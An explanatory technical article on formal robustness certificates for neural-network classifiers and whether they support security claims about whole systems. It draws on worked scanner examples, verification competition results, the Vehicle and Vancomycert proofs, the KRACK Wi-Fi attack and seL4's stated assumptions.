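# Do formal robustness guarantees for single classifiers carry over to deployed security systems?

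## What does a formal robustness guarantee say about a classifier?

A classifier is a learned function that assigns an input to a class. Security products contain many of them. Malware scanners classify files as malicious or benign, intrusion detectors classify network traffic, and filters for language models classify prompts. Researchers have known since the early 2010s that small, deliberate changes to an input can alter the class a neural network assigns to it, even when the network does well on ordinary data. This matters for security products because attackers choose their own inputs. Most defences respond to particular attacks, and new attacks then get around them. Other research tries to prove mathematically that no change within a defined set can alter the assigned class.

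A formal robustness guarantee is a proof about a function that maps numbers to a label. Companies and agencies deploy larger systems, which surround that function with parsers, rules, software updates and staff. Whether the proof supports any claim about the whole system depends first on exactly what the proof covers.

### A mail scanner and its attacker

A scanner that checks mail attachments, for example, first converts each file into a list of numbers $x$, called its features. These might include the file's size, the number of macros in it, and how random its bytes look. The classifier turns $x$ into a score $s(x)$. The scanner quarantines the file if the score is above a threshold $\tau$ and delivers it otherwise. An administrator picks $\tau$. A low value catches more malware but also quarantines more harmless files, such as invoices.

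In an evasion attack, the attacker takes a malicious file that the scanner would quarantine and alters it so that it scores $\tau$ or below but still does its damage. The difficulty depends on what the attacker knows and can change, so every claim about robustness needs a threat model, which states what the defender assumes about both.

*A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) describes the attacker's task as a search. Given an input $x$, the attacker looks for an $x^*$ that belongs to a set of admissible inputs, lies within a stated distance of $x$, and produces the behaviour the attacker wants (here, $s(x^*) \le \tau$). The paper distinguishes white-box attackers, who know the model's architecture and perhaps its parameters and gradients, from black-box attackers, who can only submit inputs and observe the predictions.

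A certificate is a proof that no such $x^*$ exists around one given $x$. It rules out every candidate in the set, so it holds whether the attacker has stolen the model or is guessing. This is an advantage over testing with known attacks. The only part of the threat model that the guarantee depends on is therefore the description of what the attacker can change.

### Local and global robustness

Write $F(x)$ for the label that the classifier gives to $x$. Local robustness at $x$ with radius $r$ is the property that, for every $x'$,

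$$\|x - x'\|_p \le r \;\Rightarrow\; F(x') = F(x).$$

The certified radius is the largest $r$ for which someone has proved this. The subscript $p$ indicates how distance is measured. $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single feature, $L_2$ is straight-line distance, $L_1$ adds up the sizes of the changes, and $L_0$ counts how many features changed. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, Bai and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 39 verification methods, points out that a proof for a negligible radius reveals little about real robustness. It adds that if the radius is too large, the set includes inputs that should get a different label, and a "robust" classifier would get them wrong.

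A local property concerns the neighbourhood of one input, and the scanner's next attachment may be far from that input. A global property, such as monotonicity, holds for all inputs. Monotonicity means that if $x'$ is at least as large as $x$ in every feature, then $s(x') \ge s(x)$. Robustness is harder to make global. Any classifier that uses two labels has a boundary between them, and two points on opposite sides of it can be arbitrarily close together but have different labels. So only a classifier that gives every input the same label can satisfy the formula above for every $x$.

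The usual solution is to let the classifier abstain. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025), a paper critical of how the field presents its certificates, gives the resulting definition: for every pair of inputs within distance $\epsilon$, the labels agree or the classifier abstains on at least one of the two. The boundary becomes a strip of abstentions at least $\epsilon$ wide. For a scanner, a person or another system has to judge the files that fall in that strip.

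### An interval bound by hand

Suppose the scanner uses two features, $a$ and $b$, with score $s = 2a - 3b + 1$ and threshold $\tau = 0$. An attachment with $(a, b) = (1, 0.5)$ scores $2 - 1.5 + 1 = 1.5$, so the scanner quarantines it.

If each feature can move by up to 0.2, the score is lowest when $a$ falls to 0.8 and $b$ rises to 0.7, which gives $1.6 - 2.1 + 1 = 0.5$. The score is therefore at least 0.5 for all such moves, and the file stays in quarantine. If each feature can move by up to 0.3, the lowest score is $1.4 - 2.4 + 1 = 0$, at $(0.7, 0.8)$, and the scanner delivers the file. Moves of up to $r$ in each feature can lower the score by as much as $5r$, so the file has a certificate for every $r$ below 0.3.

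The radius depends on both the model and the threshold. If the administrator raises $\tau$ to 1 to reduce false alarms, $1.5 - 5r$ stays above the threshold only for $r$ below 0.1, so the radius shrinks by two thirds even though the classifier is unchanged.

Interval bound propagation repeats this arithmetic through a neural network, layer by layer, and the bounds get loose. Consider a network with two hidden neurons, $u = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b)$ and $v = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)$, where ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Let the score be $u - v - 0.5$. At $(1, 0.5)$ the score is $1.5 - 0.5 - 0.5 = 0.5$. If each input can move by up to 0.2, $u$ lies between 1.1 and 1.9 and $v$ between 0.1 and 0.9, so interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of $1.1 - 0.9 - 0.5 = -0.3$ on the score. Because this bound is negative, the method cannot certify the input.

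But $u$ is smallest when $a$ is low and $v$ is largest when $a$ is high, so the two extremes cannot occur at the same input. Both neurons stay positive throughout the box, so the score is $2b - 0.5$, which never drops below 0.1, and the property holds even though the method fails to prove it.

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if it proves every true property. Interval propagation is sound, leaving aside rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic, but incomplete. Two standard methods tighten its bounds. The first carries each neuron forward as a linear expression in the inputs, so that the two appearances of $a$ cancel, which gives the exact answer in this example. The second cuts the box into smaller boxes and bounds each separately. Halving each side here raises the worst bound from $-0.3$ to $-0.1$. Cutting each side into eight raises it to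 0.05, which is enough to prove the property but requires bounding 64 boxes.

The computation required grows quickly with the size of the network. Each ReLU is either on or off, so an exhaustive encoding of a network with $n$ of them has $2^n$ cases, and the general problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves all instances efficiently. According to Meng and colleagues, designers of verifiers usually have to give up soundness, completeness, or speed in practice. Recent tools mostly give up completeness. That seems the right choice for a security product, because an incomplete verifier can fail to certify inputs that are robust, whereas an unsound one can certify inputs that are not.

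### Randomized smoothing

Bound propagation has to go through every layer, so it takes more memory and time as the model grows. Randomized smoothing uses only the model's outputs. The operator makes many copies of the input, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each, runs the classifier on all of them and returns the majority label. This procedure is called the smoothed classifier, and the certificate applies to it, not to the original model. A scanner therefore has to run the vote on every attachment for the guarantee to apply. The runs are independent, so they are easy to spread over many processors.

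The reason a certificate is possible at all is that a small shift of the input only slightly shifts the cloud of noisy copies, and so can only slightly change the vote. Cullen and colleagues give the best-performing version of the bound as

$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \Phi^{-1}(p_2)\right),$$

where $p_1$ is a lower bound on the probability of the leading class, $p_2$ an upper bound on that of the runner-up, and $\Phi^{-1}$ the inverse of the normal distribution function. The radius is in $L_2$. With noise of 0.5 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the two inverse values are 1.28 and $-1.28$, and $r = 0.25 \times 2.56 \approx 0.64$.

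Nobody can compute those probabilities exactly for a large network, so the operator estimates them from a sample, which makes the guarantee statistical. Suppose the classifier labels 900 of 1,000 noisy copies of an attachment malicious, and the operator accepts a one-in-a-thousand chance of error. The lower bound on the probability is then about 0.87, and the radius shrinks from 0.64 to about 0.56. Even if the classifier labeled all 1,000 copies malicious, the radius would be only about 1.23. The error allowance applies to each certificate separately, so a service that certified a million attachments a day on these terms would have to expect up to a thousand overstated radii a day.

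Other methods bound how fast the score can change anywhere in the input space (its Lipschitz constant) and divide the margin by that bound to get a radius. In the two-feature scanner, the bound is 5 per unit of $L_\infty$ distance, so a margin of 1.5 gives a radius of $1.5/5 = 0.3$. According to Cullen and colleagues, these methods can run ten times faster than smoothing, but they support fewer architectures and often yield smaller radii.

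### What verifiers can handle

The best public evidence on verification tools comes from VNN-COMP, a competition held every year since 2020. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool can answer that the property holds, answer that it fails and supply a counterexample, or give up. A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and giving up earns nothing. Scores on each benchmark are then scaled so that the best tool gets 100.

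*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams entered the competition and seven finished, on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. α,β-CROWN, a tool that combines linear bounds with box-splitting on graphics processors, won with 1,566.9 of a possible 1,600 points.

The 2026 edition was bigger, with thirteen tools and 24 regular benchmarks containing 3,373 instances (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). α,β-CROWN won again, settling 3,164 instances (94%) with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months by having an AI coding agent, Claude Code, write it. None of Vibecheck's answers on the regular track counted as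 wrong.

Improvements in verification tools are easiest to see on old problems. The ACAS Xu benchmark contains 186 properties of small networks that issue turn advisories to aircraft. The first attempts to verify these properties took between seconds and days per property, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all of them with a limit of about two minutes per property. A network's size also no longer reliably predicts how hard it is to verify. The winning tool solved all 18 instances on an image network with 138 million parameters, with properties covering changes to anywhere from one pixel to every pixel. On two vision transformers with roughly 70,000 parameters, it solved 123 of 200. The benchmark of malware classifiers was among the easy ones.

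Verification tools can also prove some global properties. The cersyve benchmark requires proofs over the entire bounded state space of a control system, and three tools solved all 12 instances. Those systems have two to six input dimensions. The malware classifiers in the competition have about 4,000, and the properties tested on them are local.

To help readers judge how far to trust a "proved" result, the table gives the regular-track counts for the tools that entered both years, and for Vibecheck. The "wrong" columns include failures to supply a valid counterexample, so not every entry is a false proof.

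| Tool | Solved, 2025 | Wrong, 2025 (no tolerance) | Wrong, 2025 (tolerance of one millionth) | Solved, 2026 | Wrong, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,575 | 0 | 0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | – | – | – | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 2,092 | 0 | 2 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,437 | 5 | 17 | 2,637 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,101 | 0 | 19 | 1,991 | 0 |
| CORA | 1,872 | 2 | 20 | 1,776 | 1 |
| nnenum | 1,596 | 0 | 0 | 1,378 | 58 |
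| SobolBox | 1,439 | 55 | 437 | 559 | 2 |

The two 2025 columns differ because rounding can make the same counterexample succeed on one machine and narrowly miss on another. If the judges accept near misses, every tool that claimed to have proved the property is marked wrong. Under the organisers' 2026 rule, a near miss within a small output tolerance still earns points but no longer counts against another tool's proof. SobolBox infers bounds from samples of the network, and its developer describes its proofs as high-confidence but unsound. On some large networks, NNV's developers use a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees. "Verified" in a results table can therefore mean somewhat different things.

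Disagreement between tools exposes an error only if somebody finds a counterexample, and perhaps nobody can for a hard instance. The organisers therefore include benchmarks that test the verifiers. SAT ReLU encodes 100 logical formulas, half of them satisfiable, as networks, so the right answers are known in advance. The 2025 version of SoundnessBench consisted entirely of false properties whose counterexamples standard attacks struggle to find, so a verifier that claimed to prove one probably had a bug.

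The vision transformer benchmark offers no such check, because its designers filtered out most instances with known counterexamples. Kaulen and colleagues caution that it may not reveal unsound tools. In 2026 a tool called ACT, which finished tenth overall, returned "proved" for all 200 of the benchmark's properties, 77 more than the winner. ACT may have found a good method, but a program that printed "proved" every time would have got the same score, and ten of ACT's results on other benchmarks were marked wrong. The organisers plan eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check, which would settle such cases.

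### Verified robust accuracy

The standard measure of how many inputs get a certificate is verified robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that a verifier proves robust at a given radius. This figure is more useful to a buyer of a classifier than a competition score, which measures verification tools.

Certified accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly and with a guarantee, is usually well below ordinary accuracy. Ladner and colleagues report figures for six image classifiers trained specifically to be easy to certify. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, one network classified 83.54% of test images correctly, and 66.04% were both correct and certified against changes of 2/255 in every colour value. A network of the same design for changes of 8/255 reached 57.19% and 35.49%, so ordinary accuracy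 fell nearly as much as certified accuracy.

The figure is a lower bound because an image counts as uncertified when the verifier runs out of time. For a wider network at 2/255, verified accuracy was 60.28%, and another 14.33% of the checks were still undecided after 1,000 seconds. The true share of robust, correct answers could be anywhere from 60% to nearly 75%.

### What a certificate leaves open

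Verified robust accuracy depends partly on whether the classifier is correct, which can be checked on a test set because every input is already labelled. Incoming mail has no labels, so the same check can't be made when a message arrives. Cullen and colleagues start from this problem to argue that certified robustness does not yet imply security.

Their first theorem is almost trivial to prove. A certificate at $x$ may belong to a correct or an incorrect label, so its existence does not show whether someone has tampered with $x$. It establishes only the distance within which the label stays constant. They illustrate this with a useless classifier that gives every input the same class with probability 0.75, and every input still gets a certificate.

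The same thing can happen when someone attacks the two-feature scanner. The malicious file at $(1, 0.5)$ has a certificate for every radius below 0.3. The attacker changes each feature by 0.5, which moves the file to $(0.5, 1.0)$. The score is now $1 - 3 + 1 = -1$, so the scanner delivers the file. It also certifies the "benign" label, because the score stays at or below zero if each feature changes by up to another 0.2. The scanner never receives the original file, whose certificate was for the correct label, "malicious".

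The certificate is more useful than the theorem suggests, though, because distance is symmetric. If the received file has a certified radius of $r$ and the attacker moved it by no more than $r$, the original must have had the same label. A successful attack can therefore only end at a point whose certified radius is smaller than the distance the attacker moved the file (above, 0.2 against 0.5). Cullen and colleagues agree that the guarantee keeps the prediction constant against an attacker known to be bounded by $\epsilon$, but they add that this does not make the prediction correct. The guarantee's usefulness then depends on whether anything enforces the bound. With images, one can at least argue that a person would notice large changes. Nobody looks at the feature vector of a mail attachment, and its author is free to change it by much more than the certified radius.

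Their second theorem concerns the measure of distance. Suppose a classifier has a certificate of radius $r_p$ in the $L_p$ measure, and the attacker's budget is in $L_q$. In $d$ dimensions the certificate covers the attacker only up to

$$r_q = \min\left(d^{\,1/q - 1/p},\, 1\right) r_p.$$

When $q$ is smaller than $p$, nothing is lost. When it is larger, the loss grows with the dimension. For example, if the guarantee has an $L_2$ radius of 1 in 10,000 dimensions and an attacker can change every coordinate slightly, it covers changes of up to $1/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.01$ per coordinate, because 10,000 changes of 0.01 add up to a straight-line distance of exactly 1. The theorem does not rule out attacks that use larger changes, but it does not prove that they exist. A radius therefore means little unless its measure and dimension are also given.

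The paper also claims that certificates can help an attacker. A radius marks a region that contains no adversarial examples, so an attacker who knows the radius can skip that region and search more efficiently. Cullen and co-authors therefore advise sharing certificates only with people who have trusted access to the model. This is a sensible reason not to publish radii, but defenders can still compute them for their own use.

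A scanner that provably resists small changes is better than one that does not, even if its protection is partial, and no other security measure has to be complete before people may use it. Cullen and colleagues accept that even incomplete improvements enhance security. But they argue that deployers who see the word "guarantee" are tempted to relax, skip other safeguards and stop improving the model, which results in "security theater". They answer the objection that certificates are for now a tool for specialists by saying that non-specialists will end up reading the claims anyway.

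That answer rests on a prediction about how deployers behave, supported mostly by an analogy with differential privacy, where critics have warned that privacy guarantees can turn into advertising. The paper reports no case of a company buying a certified classifier and then dropping its other defences, though this may well happen. For now, the reply holds for the classifier, and the worry is about how vendors market it. A vendor could address most of this worry by replacing "certified robust" with the specific claim that a stated share of files in a named test set are correctly labelled at threshold $\tau$ and keep that label under any feature change of at most $r$ in a stated measure.

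## How can a proof about a network become a proof about the program around it?

People who buy a mail scanner want to know which attachments will reach their inboxes, but a certificate covers only the score that a classifier gives to a list of numbers. In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) explain how to get from one to the other with three separate proofs. Researchers have completed all three for a few small control systems, including a simulated car and a drug-dosing controller. An attacker is much harder to describe than a car's surroundings.

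### The three proofs

The network is a function $f$ from numbers to numbers. An input conversion $e$ turns a real object, such as a file, into numbers, and an output conversion $u$ turns the network's answer into something the other software can use, such as the verdict "malicious". Together they form a component, $u \circ f \circ e$, which takes a file and returns a verdict. Write $S(h)$ for the surrounding program when it uses a component $h$. Let $A$ be a property of the network, $B$ a property of the component and $C$ a property of the whole program. Someone then has to prove:

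$$A(f)$$

$$\forall g:\; A(g) \Rightarrow B(u \circ g \circ e)$$

$$\forall h:\; B(h) \Rightarrow C(S(h))$$

The top line is about the actual network. The middle line means that surrounding any network with property $A$ with the conversions produces a component with property $B$. The bottom line means that any component with property $B$ gives the program property $C$. Together, the three lines imply $C(S(u \circ f \circ e))$, the claim about the whole program.

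To apply this to the two-feature scanner, suppose $a$ is the number of macros divided by ten and $b$ is the file's size in megabytes. The malicious file at $(1, 0.5)$ then has ten macros and takes up half a megabyte.

Property $A$ is that the score stays above 0 if neither feature moves by more than 0.2 from that point. The interval calculation already proved this by finding a lowest score of 0.5.

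Property $B$ is about files, and it holds if the component returns "malicious" for every version of the malicious file that an attacker can make by adding or removing up to two macros and changing the size by up to 0.2 megabytes. To derive $B$ from $A$, someone has to show that the feature extractor maps each of those files to a point inside the box, and that the component turns every positive score into the verdict "malicious".

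Property $C$ is that none of those versions reaches an inbox. This proof concerns only the code around the classifier. It must show that every attachment goes through the classifier, that a "malicious" verdict always leads to quarantine, and that nothing else can release the file.

If the vendor retrains the classifier every week, only $A(f)$ needs a new proof each time. The other two proofs are stated for "any network" and "any component", so they stay valid until somebody changes the feature extractor or the mail-handling code.

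It makes sense to choose the properties by starting with what the customer wants from the program and working back to what the network must satisfy. Someone who starts with whatever certificate a tool can produce may end up with a $C$ that nobody cares about.

### The premises of a security claim

Even with all three proofs in hand, a claim about real inboxes depends on five premises.

1. The attacker stays within the proved set. If the attacker pads the example file with half a megabyte of junk, $b$ rises to 1, the score falls to exactly 0 and the scanner delivers the file. No theorem is false, because the proof never covered that much padding.
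2. The features match the files. If the extractor reads the number of macros from a header that the attacker can falsify, a small change to the file can produce a large change in $a$.
3. The running code matches the model. The proof is about a mathematical function, and the scanner runs software that rounds its numbers.
4. The other components cooperate. A mail server that delivers attachments unscanned when the scanner times out would break this premise, as would a list of trusted senders whose mail skips the check.
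5. Conditions stay the same. If the administrator raises the threshold from 0 to 0.5, the variant that scores 0.5 gets through.

Every proof also depends on the tool that produced or checked it, and the competition results show that some verifiers make mistakes.

If a premise fails, the proof no longer supports the claim, though the scanner may still be secure. The three-step method helps most with matching features to files and with cooperation between components, since it turns both into statements that someone can prove. It helps much less with the other premises, because it assumes the attacker's limits in $B$ and treats $f$, $e$, $u$ and $S$ as fixed mathematical objects, even if the software later changes.

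### Vehicle and the car in a crosswind

Neither of the usual kinds of tool suits the middle proof. Interactive theorem provers, in which a person writes a proof and the computer checks each step, are good for reasoning about programs but cannot handle big networks. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2024) puts the largest network verified purely inside one at a few hundred neurons. Network verifiers can handle millions of neurons, but they work with inequalities between numbers and cannot represent a file or a metre. Both papers call the missing connection the embedding gap. Until recently, engineers wrote the same property three times, for the training software, the verifier and the theorem prover, and judged by eye whether the versions agreed.

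Vehicle is a language for writing the property once, in terms a domain expert can read. Its compiler turns that text into a training penalty, queries for the network verifier Marabou, and code for the theorem prover Agda.

Daggitt and colleagues demonstrate this with a simulated car that travels along a straight road 6 metres wide in a crosswind. At each time step, the network receives the current and previous sensor readings, $x$ and $y$, of the car's position relative to the middle of the road, and outputs a change in sideways velocity, $f(x, y)$. They prove that the car never leaves the road if the wind speed changes by at most 1 per step and the sensor is never off by more than 0.25.

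The property they need from the network is

$$|f(x,y) + 2x - y| < 1.25 \quad \text{whenever } |x|, |y| \le 3.25.$$

The number 1.25 comes from the equations of motion. If the car was at $p'$ and is now at $p$, then without steering or a change in wind it would move by $p - p'$ again and end up at $2p - p'$. The network's correction and the shift in the wind add to that. The network receives readings $x$ and $y$ instead of the true positions $p$ and $p'$, which puts $2x - y$ off by at most $2 \times 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75$. The wind shift adds at most 1, so the next position is less than $1.25 + 0.75 + 1 = 3$ metres from the middle of the road, and the edge is at 3. The next reading is then at most 3.25, so the same argument applies at every later step.

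Agda checks the argument about motion. Marabou searches for a pair of inputs that violates the inequality and finds none. Vehicle converts units between the two. The network takes inputs scaled from the range $-4$ to 4 metres onto the range 0 to 1, so Vehicle's compiler rewrites 3.25 metres as 0.90625 in Marabou's queries.

Vehicle also records a digital fingerprint of the network file. If somebody retrains the network, the fingerprint no longer matches and Agda rejects the proof until Marabou has run again. A security vendor could copy this feature, since it detects one common change in conditions.

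The proof still relies on Vehicle's report of Marabou's result, which Agda accepts without checking. Daggitt and colleagues proved that the translations for training and for the verifier are correct, but did not prove this for the translation into Agda. The whole proof also assumes exact real numbers, which deployed networks do not use. Daggitt and colleagues call the car example a toy scenario. In *Vehicle*, an earlier paper on the same tool, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2022) proved the same theorem for a network of over 20,000 neurons, roughly a thousand times as many as in previous proofs of this kind, though they acknowledged that the task needed far fewer.

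Few other tools are designed to do this. Cordeiro and colleagues list five things a full chain needs: precise semantics, a bridge across the embedding gap, a link to the deployed implementation, proofs that a separate program can check, and support for training. None of the tools they compare has all five. In their comparison, α,β-CROWN, which keeps winning the verification competition, has none. It is designed only to prove $A(f)$, which it does very well.

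### A drug-dosing controller

In *Vancomycert*, Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) applied the same approach to a higher-stakes problem, choosing doses of vancomycin. Vancomycin is an antibiotic for severe infections, and too much of it can damage the kidneys. They trained a small network, with hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons, to choose a dose every 12 hours. Its inputs are the drug's concentration in the blood and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. They proved that the concentration never exceeds a limit $L$, however many doses the network gives.

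The proof needs a model of the body. Theirs treats the body as a single well-mixed volume $V$ that absorbs the drug at rate $k_a$ and eliminates it at rate $k_e$. A dose $D$ adds the following concentration after time $t$:

$$q(D,t) = \frac{D\,k_a}{V(k_a - k_e)}\left(e^{-k_e t} - e^{-k_a t}\right).$$

This rises to a peak and then falls. The height of the peak is proportional to the dose, so for a given patient it is $\kappa D$ for some constant $\kappa$. If the concentration is $c$ when the network chooses the dose $f(c)$, it is enough that

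$$c + \kappa f(c) \le L.$$

The peak of the new dose must be no larger than the room left below the limit. The theorem requires doses to be far enough apart that each one peaks before the next is given. All the earlier doses are therefore wearing off when a new one is given, so the total can't exceed $c + \kappa f(c)$. The same reasoning applies to the next dose.

This inequality is linear in the network's output, so Marabou can check it. Rocq, another theorem prover, handles the exponentials and the unlimited time span. Sirman and colleagues say that this is the first project to run Vehicle's whole pipeline. They also credit an earlier method, VerSAILLE, with a similar result for aircraft collision avoidance. VerSAILLE takes a control strategy that a theorem prover has shown to be safe and derives from it the conditions the network must satisfy.

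The theorem depends on many assumptions. Patients must be between 18 and 89 years old and weigh between 50 and 100 kilograms, and their temperature and blood count must lie in stated ranges. Each patient's absorption and elimination rates must also be known. The network receives the exact concentration from the model, whereas the car proof allowed for sensor error. The model describes a drug taken by mouth, but hospitals normally give vancomycin for severe infections by drip, because the gut absorbs very little of it. Rocq also takes the result from the verifier, Marabou, as an axiom, so a bug in Marabou could invalidate the proof.

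The theorem as printed also has a gap, because its total includes only the doses that the controller gives. Any drug already in the patient's blood at the start affects the first dose but isn't counted in the total. The gap is probably easy to repair, since leftover drug normally declines, but a reader who knew only the headline result would not suspect it.

Nobody tested whether the network treats infections well, either. It learned from 50 simulated patients, and its designers wanted only to show that a network could satisfy the property. A controller that gave almost no drug would also satisfy it. Similarly, the scanner's classifier would be perfectly robust but useless if it quarantined everything.

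### Controllers in a closed loop

The dosing proof covers unlimited time because Sirman and colleagues found an inequality that every dose preserves. For many controllers nobody has found one, so tools follow the system forward in time instead. A tool starts with a box of possible states, bounds the network's outputs over that box, and uses the equations of motion to calculate a new set of states the system could be in when the network next acts. It repeats these steps from each new set until it reaches a time limit. If no set along the way contains an unsafe state, the system is safe up to that limit.

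Each set is somewhat too large, as with interval bounds in a single network. The excess accumulates because every cycle starts from the oversized set that the previous cycle produced. After enough cycles, the set can become too large to prove anything, so these methods give guarantees only for a limited time.

The annual ARCH-COMP competition tests such tools. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives results for four tools on 12 benchmarks. The table shows some of these results, with computing times in seconds. A dash means the report gives no result.

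| Benchmark | Period covered | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeps a safe distance | 5 s | proved (3.2) | proved (2.9) | proved (0.1) | proved (0.5) |
| Single pendulum | 1 s | proved (4.1) | proved (0.6) | disproved (0.03) | proved (4.1) |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 1 s | undecided | proved (67) | – | proved (825) |
| Quadrotor | 5 s | proved (33) | proved (3,466) | – | undecided |
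| Robot navigation, standard controller | 6 s | proved (412) | proved (135) | – | undecided |
| Robot navigation, robust controller | 6 s | proved (2.3) | proved (22) | proved (33) | proved (7.6) |
| Spacecraft docking | 40 s | undecided | – | – | undecided |

The networks are tiny by current standards, with at most about a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. Verifiers that analyze a network on its own can handle far larger ones. The results have hardly changed since 2025, although JuliaReach became faster. Spacecraft docking remains unsolved, even though both the network and the physics are fairly simple, because the safety rule is a nonlinear speed limit that depends on distance. CORA's simulations look stable, but the sets it calculates grow uncontrollably.

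Tools sometimes succeed only by proving a weaker claim. CORA verified a cart that balances a pole only after each side of the box of starting states was shrunk to 40% of its length, which leaves less than 3% of the original four-dimensional volume. Training can also make verification faster. The robust navigation controller was trained on whole sets of states instead of single points, and CORA verified it about 180 times faster than the standard one.

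The tools give different results for the single pendulum because they model the network's timing differently. Three tools model a network that reads the pendulum's position every 0.05 seconds and holds its output steady in between. Immrax models a network that responds continuously, and in that model the pendulum reaches the safe region too late. Both results are correct for the system each tool analysed, so whoever installs the controller has to know which model fits the hardware.

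### From physical surroundings to attackers

In one of the aircraft benchmarks, whether the system is safe depends on how the pilot responds to the network. The network advises the pilot to climb or descend, and the pilot can follow most of the advice with any of three accelerations. The safety property should hold for every choice, but the organisers allowed tools to check a fixed rule for choosing instead. For an aircraft that starts out descending at 22.5 feet per second, the tools CORA and CROWN-Reach both prove safety if the pilot always takes the middle acceleration, but both find a near collision if the pilot always takes the worst one.

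The middle option may be a reasonable assumption for a pilot, but an attacker will look for the worst option and has far more than three to choose from.

The same difference matters when a premise is only slightly wrong. The car theorem assumes that the wind never shifts by more than 1 per step. Engineers can measure how often gusts exceed that, and the gusts won't become more frequent because somebody published the proof. Suppose that one in every 100,000 possible edits to a malicious file falls outside the scanner's proved set and gets the file delivered. That would be a small risk if edits happened at random, but an attacker needs to find only one such edit and can then send the resulting file to a million people.

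Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, argued that existing methods could not deliver provable guarantees for whole systems with learned parts, and proposed a popular fallback, statistical guarantees. The car and dosing proofs suggest that they were too pessimistic about small, well-described systems. Their proposal is sensible for larger ones, but it measures reliability as the chance of failure on a randomly selected input, so it is of limited use against attackers, who don't select their inputs at random.

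Physics also supplies the model. The equations for a pendulum are known and don't change. No comparable equation describes the edits that keep a piece of malware working, so the set in property $B$ is a list that somebody wrote down. The goal is hard to state too. Daggitt and colleagues concede that Vehicle does not easily apply to language and vision, where nobody has a clear definition of a correct answer. "Malicious" has no clear definition either, which is why $C$ in the scanner example concerned variants of one known file rather than malware in general.

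Security has one advantage over control engineering, because the defender owns some of the software around the classifier. A mail gateway can refuse every attachment above 10 megabytes, and a proof can then assume that limit even for files from attackers. But the gateway can enforce only limits that it can check on the file it receives. It can't enforce "at most 0.2 megabytes larger than the original", because it never receives the original. The property of the car's controller relies on a limit that can be checked this way, since it covers every pair of readings up to 3.25 metres from the middle of the road. Local robustness certificates are harder to use in a larger proof because they are tied to particular inputs.

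### A proved handshake and a broken protocol

Cryptographers have long seen attackers break systems containing parts that had been correctly proved secure. The best-known recent case is WPA2, the standard that protected Wi-Fi networks in 2017. When a device joins a network, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a fresh encryption key. Researchers proved this four-way handshake secure in 2005, but twelve years later Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens found an attack, known as KRACK, that affected every Wi-Fi device in some form. In *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017), the cryptographer Matthew Green asked how the flaw had gone unnoticed despite the proof.

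Vanhoef describes the attack in *Key Reinstallation Attacks*. After the device receives the third message, it replies with the fourth and installs the new key. It then encrypts each packet using the key and a packet number that increases by one each time. Because radio messages can get lost, the access point sends the third message again if it receives no reply. The device then installs the same key again, which resets the packet number to its starting value.

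An attacker between the two can cause this deliberately by blocking the fourth message. The device then encrypts new packets with packet numbers it has already used, and the encryption is secure only if no number repeats under the same key. Depending on the cipher, the attacker can decrypt packets, replay them or forge new ones. Some versions of Android and Linux were even more vulnerable because they installed an all-zero key.

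The 2005 proof still holds. It established that the key stays secret and that both sides are who they claim to be, and both remain true during the attack. According to Vanhoef, the proofs did not model when a device should install the key. In terms of the three-step method, the handshake had its property $A$, and the encryption was secure for any component that never reused a packet number, but nobody had proved that the handshake met that condition.

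Oddly, Windows and Apple's iOS 10 escaped the attack on the four-way handshake because they ignored repeats of the third message, which violated the standard. A proof that they followed the standard exactly would have been a proof that they were vulnerable. (Both were still open to a related attack on another handshake.)

Galois, a formal verification company, defended the proofs. Its *Formal Methods and the KRACK Vulnerability* argues that the proofs left out the behaviour where the flaw appears, and that a careful reader could have used them to see where to look next. That seems right, though nobody published the attack for 12 years. Galois also warns researchers against summarising a narrow theorem as "we have proved this protocol secure", because the protocol may still have flaws that the theorem doesn't rule out. The words "certified robust" on a scanner's data sheet can mislead readers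 in the same way.

The eventual repair is less encouraging for verifying systems piece by piece. Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, built the first model detailed enough to detect KRACK. It had to include the handshakes, a sleep mode, the encryption protocol and their interactions. The standard runs to more than 3,000 pages, and they saw "little hope for modular reasoning" about it. Their analysis gave the first argument of any kind that the patched protocol meets its security goals, three years after the patches. The three-step method needs boundaries between components that are clean enough to state as properties, and a mail system that has grown over decades may not have them.

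### Assumptions that someone can check

The proof of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, shows a better way to present such results. A kernel is the core program that controls memory and keeps other programs apart. The proof covers seL4's C code and, on some processors, the binary that runs. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the proof leaves out, including about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors, about 1,200 lines of start-up code, the management of memory caches, the hardware itself, and devices that can write to memory without going through the processor. Anyone who attaches such a device has to verify its driver, or the proof no longer applies.

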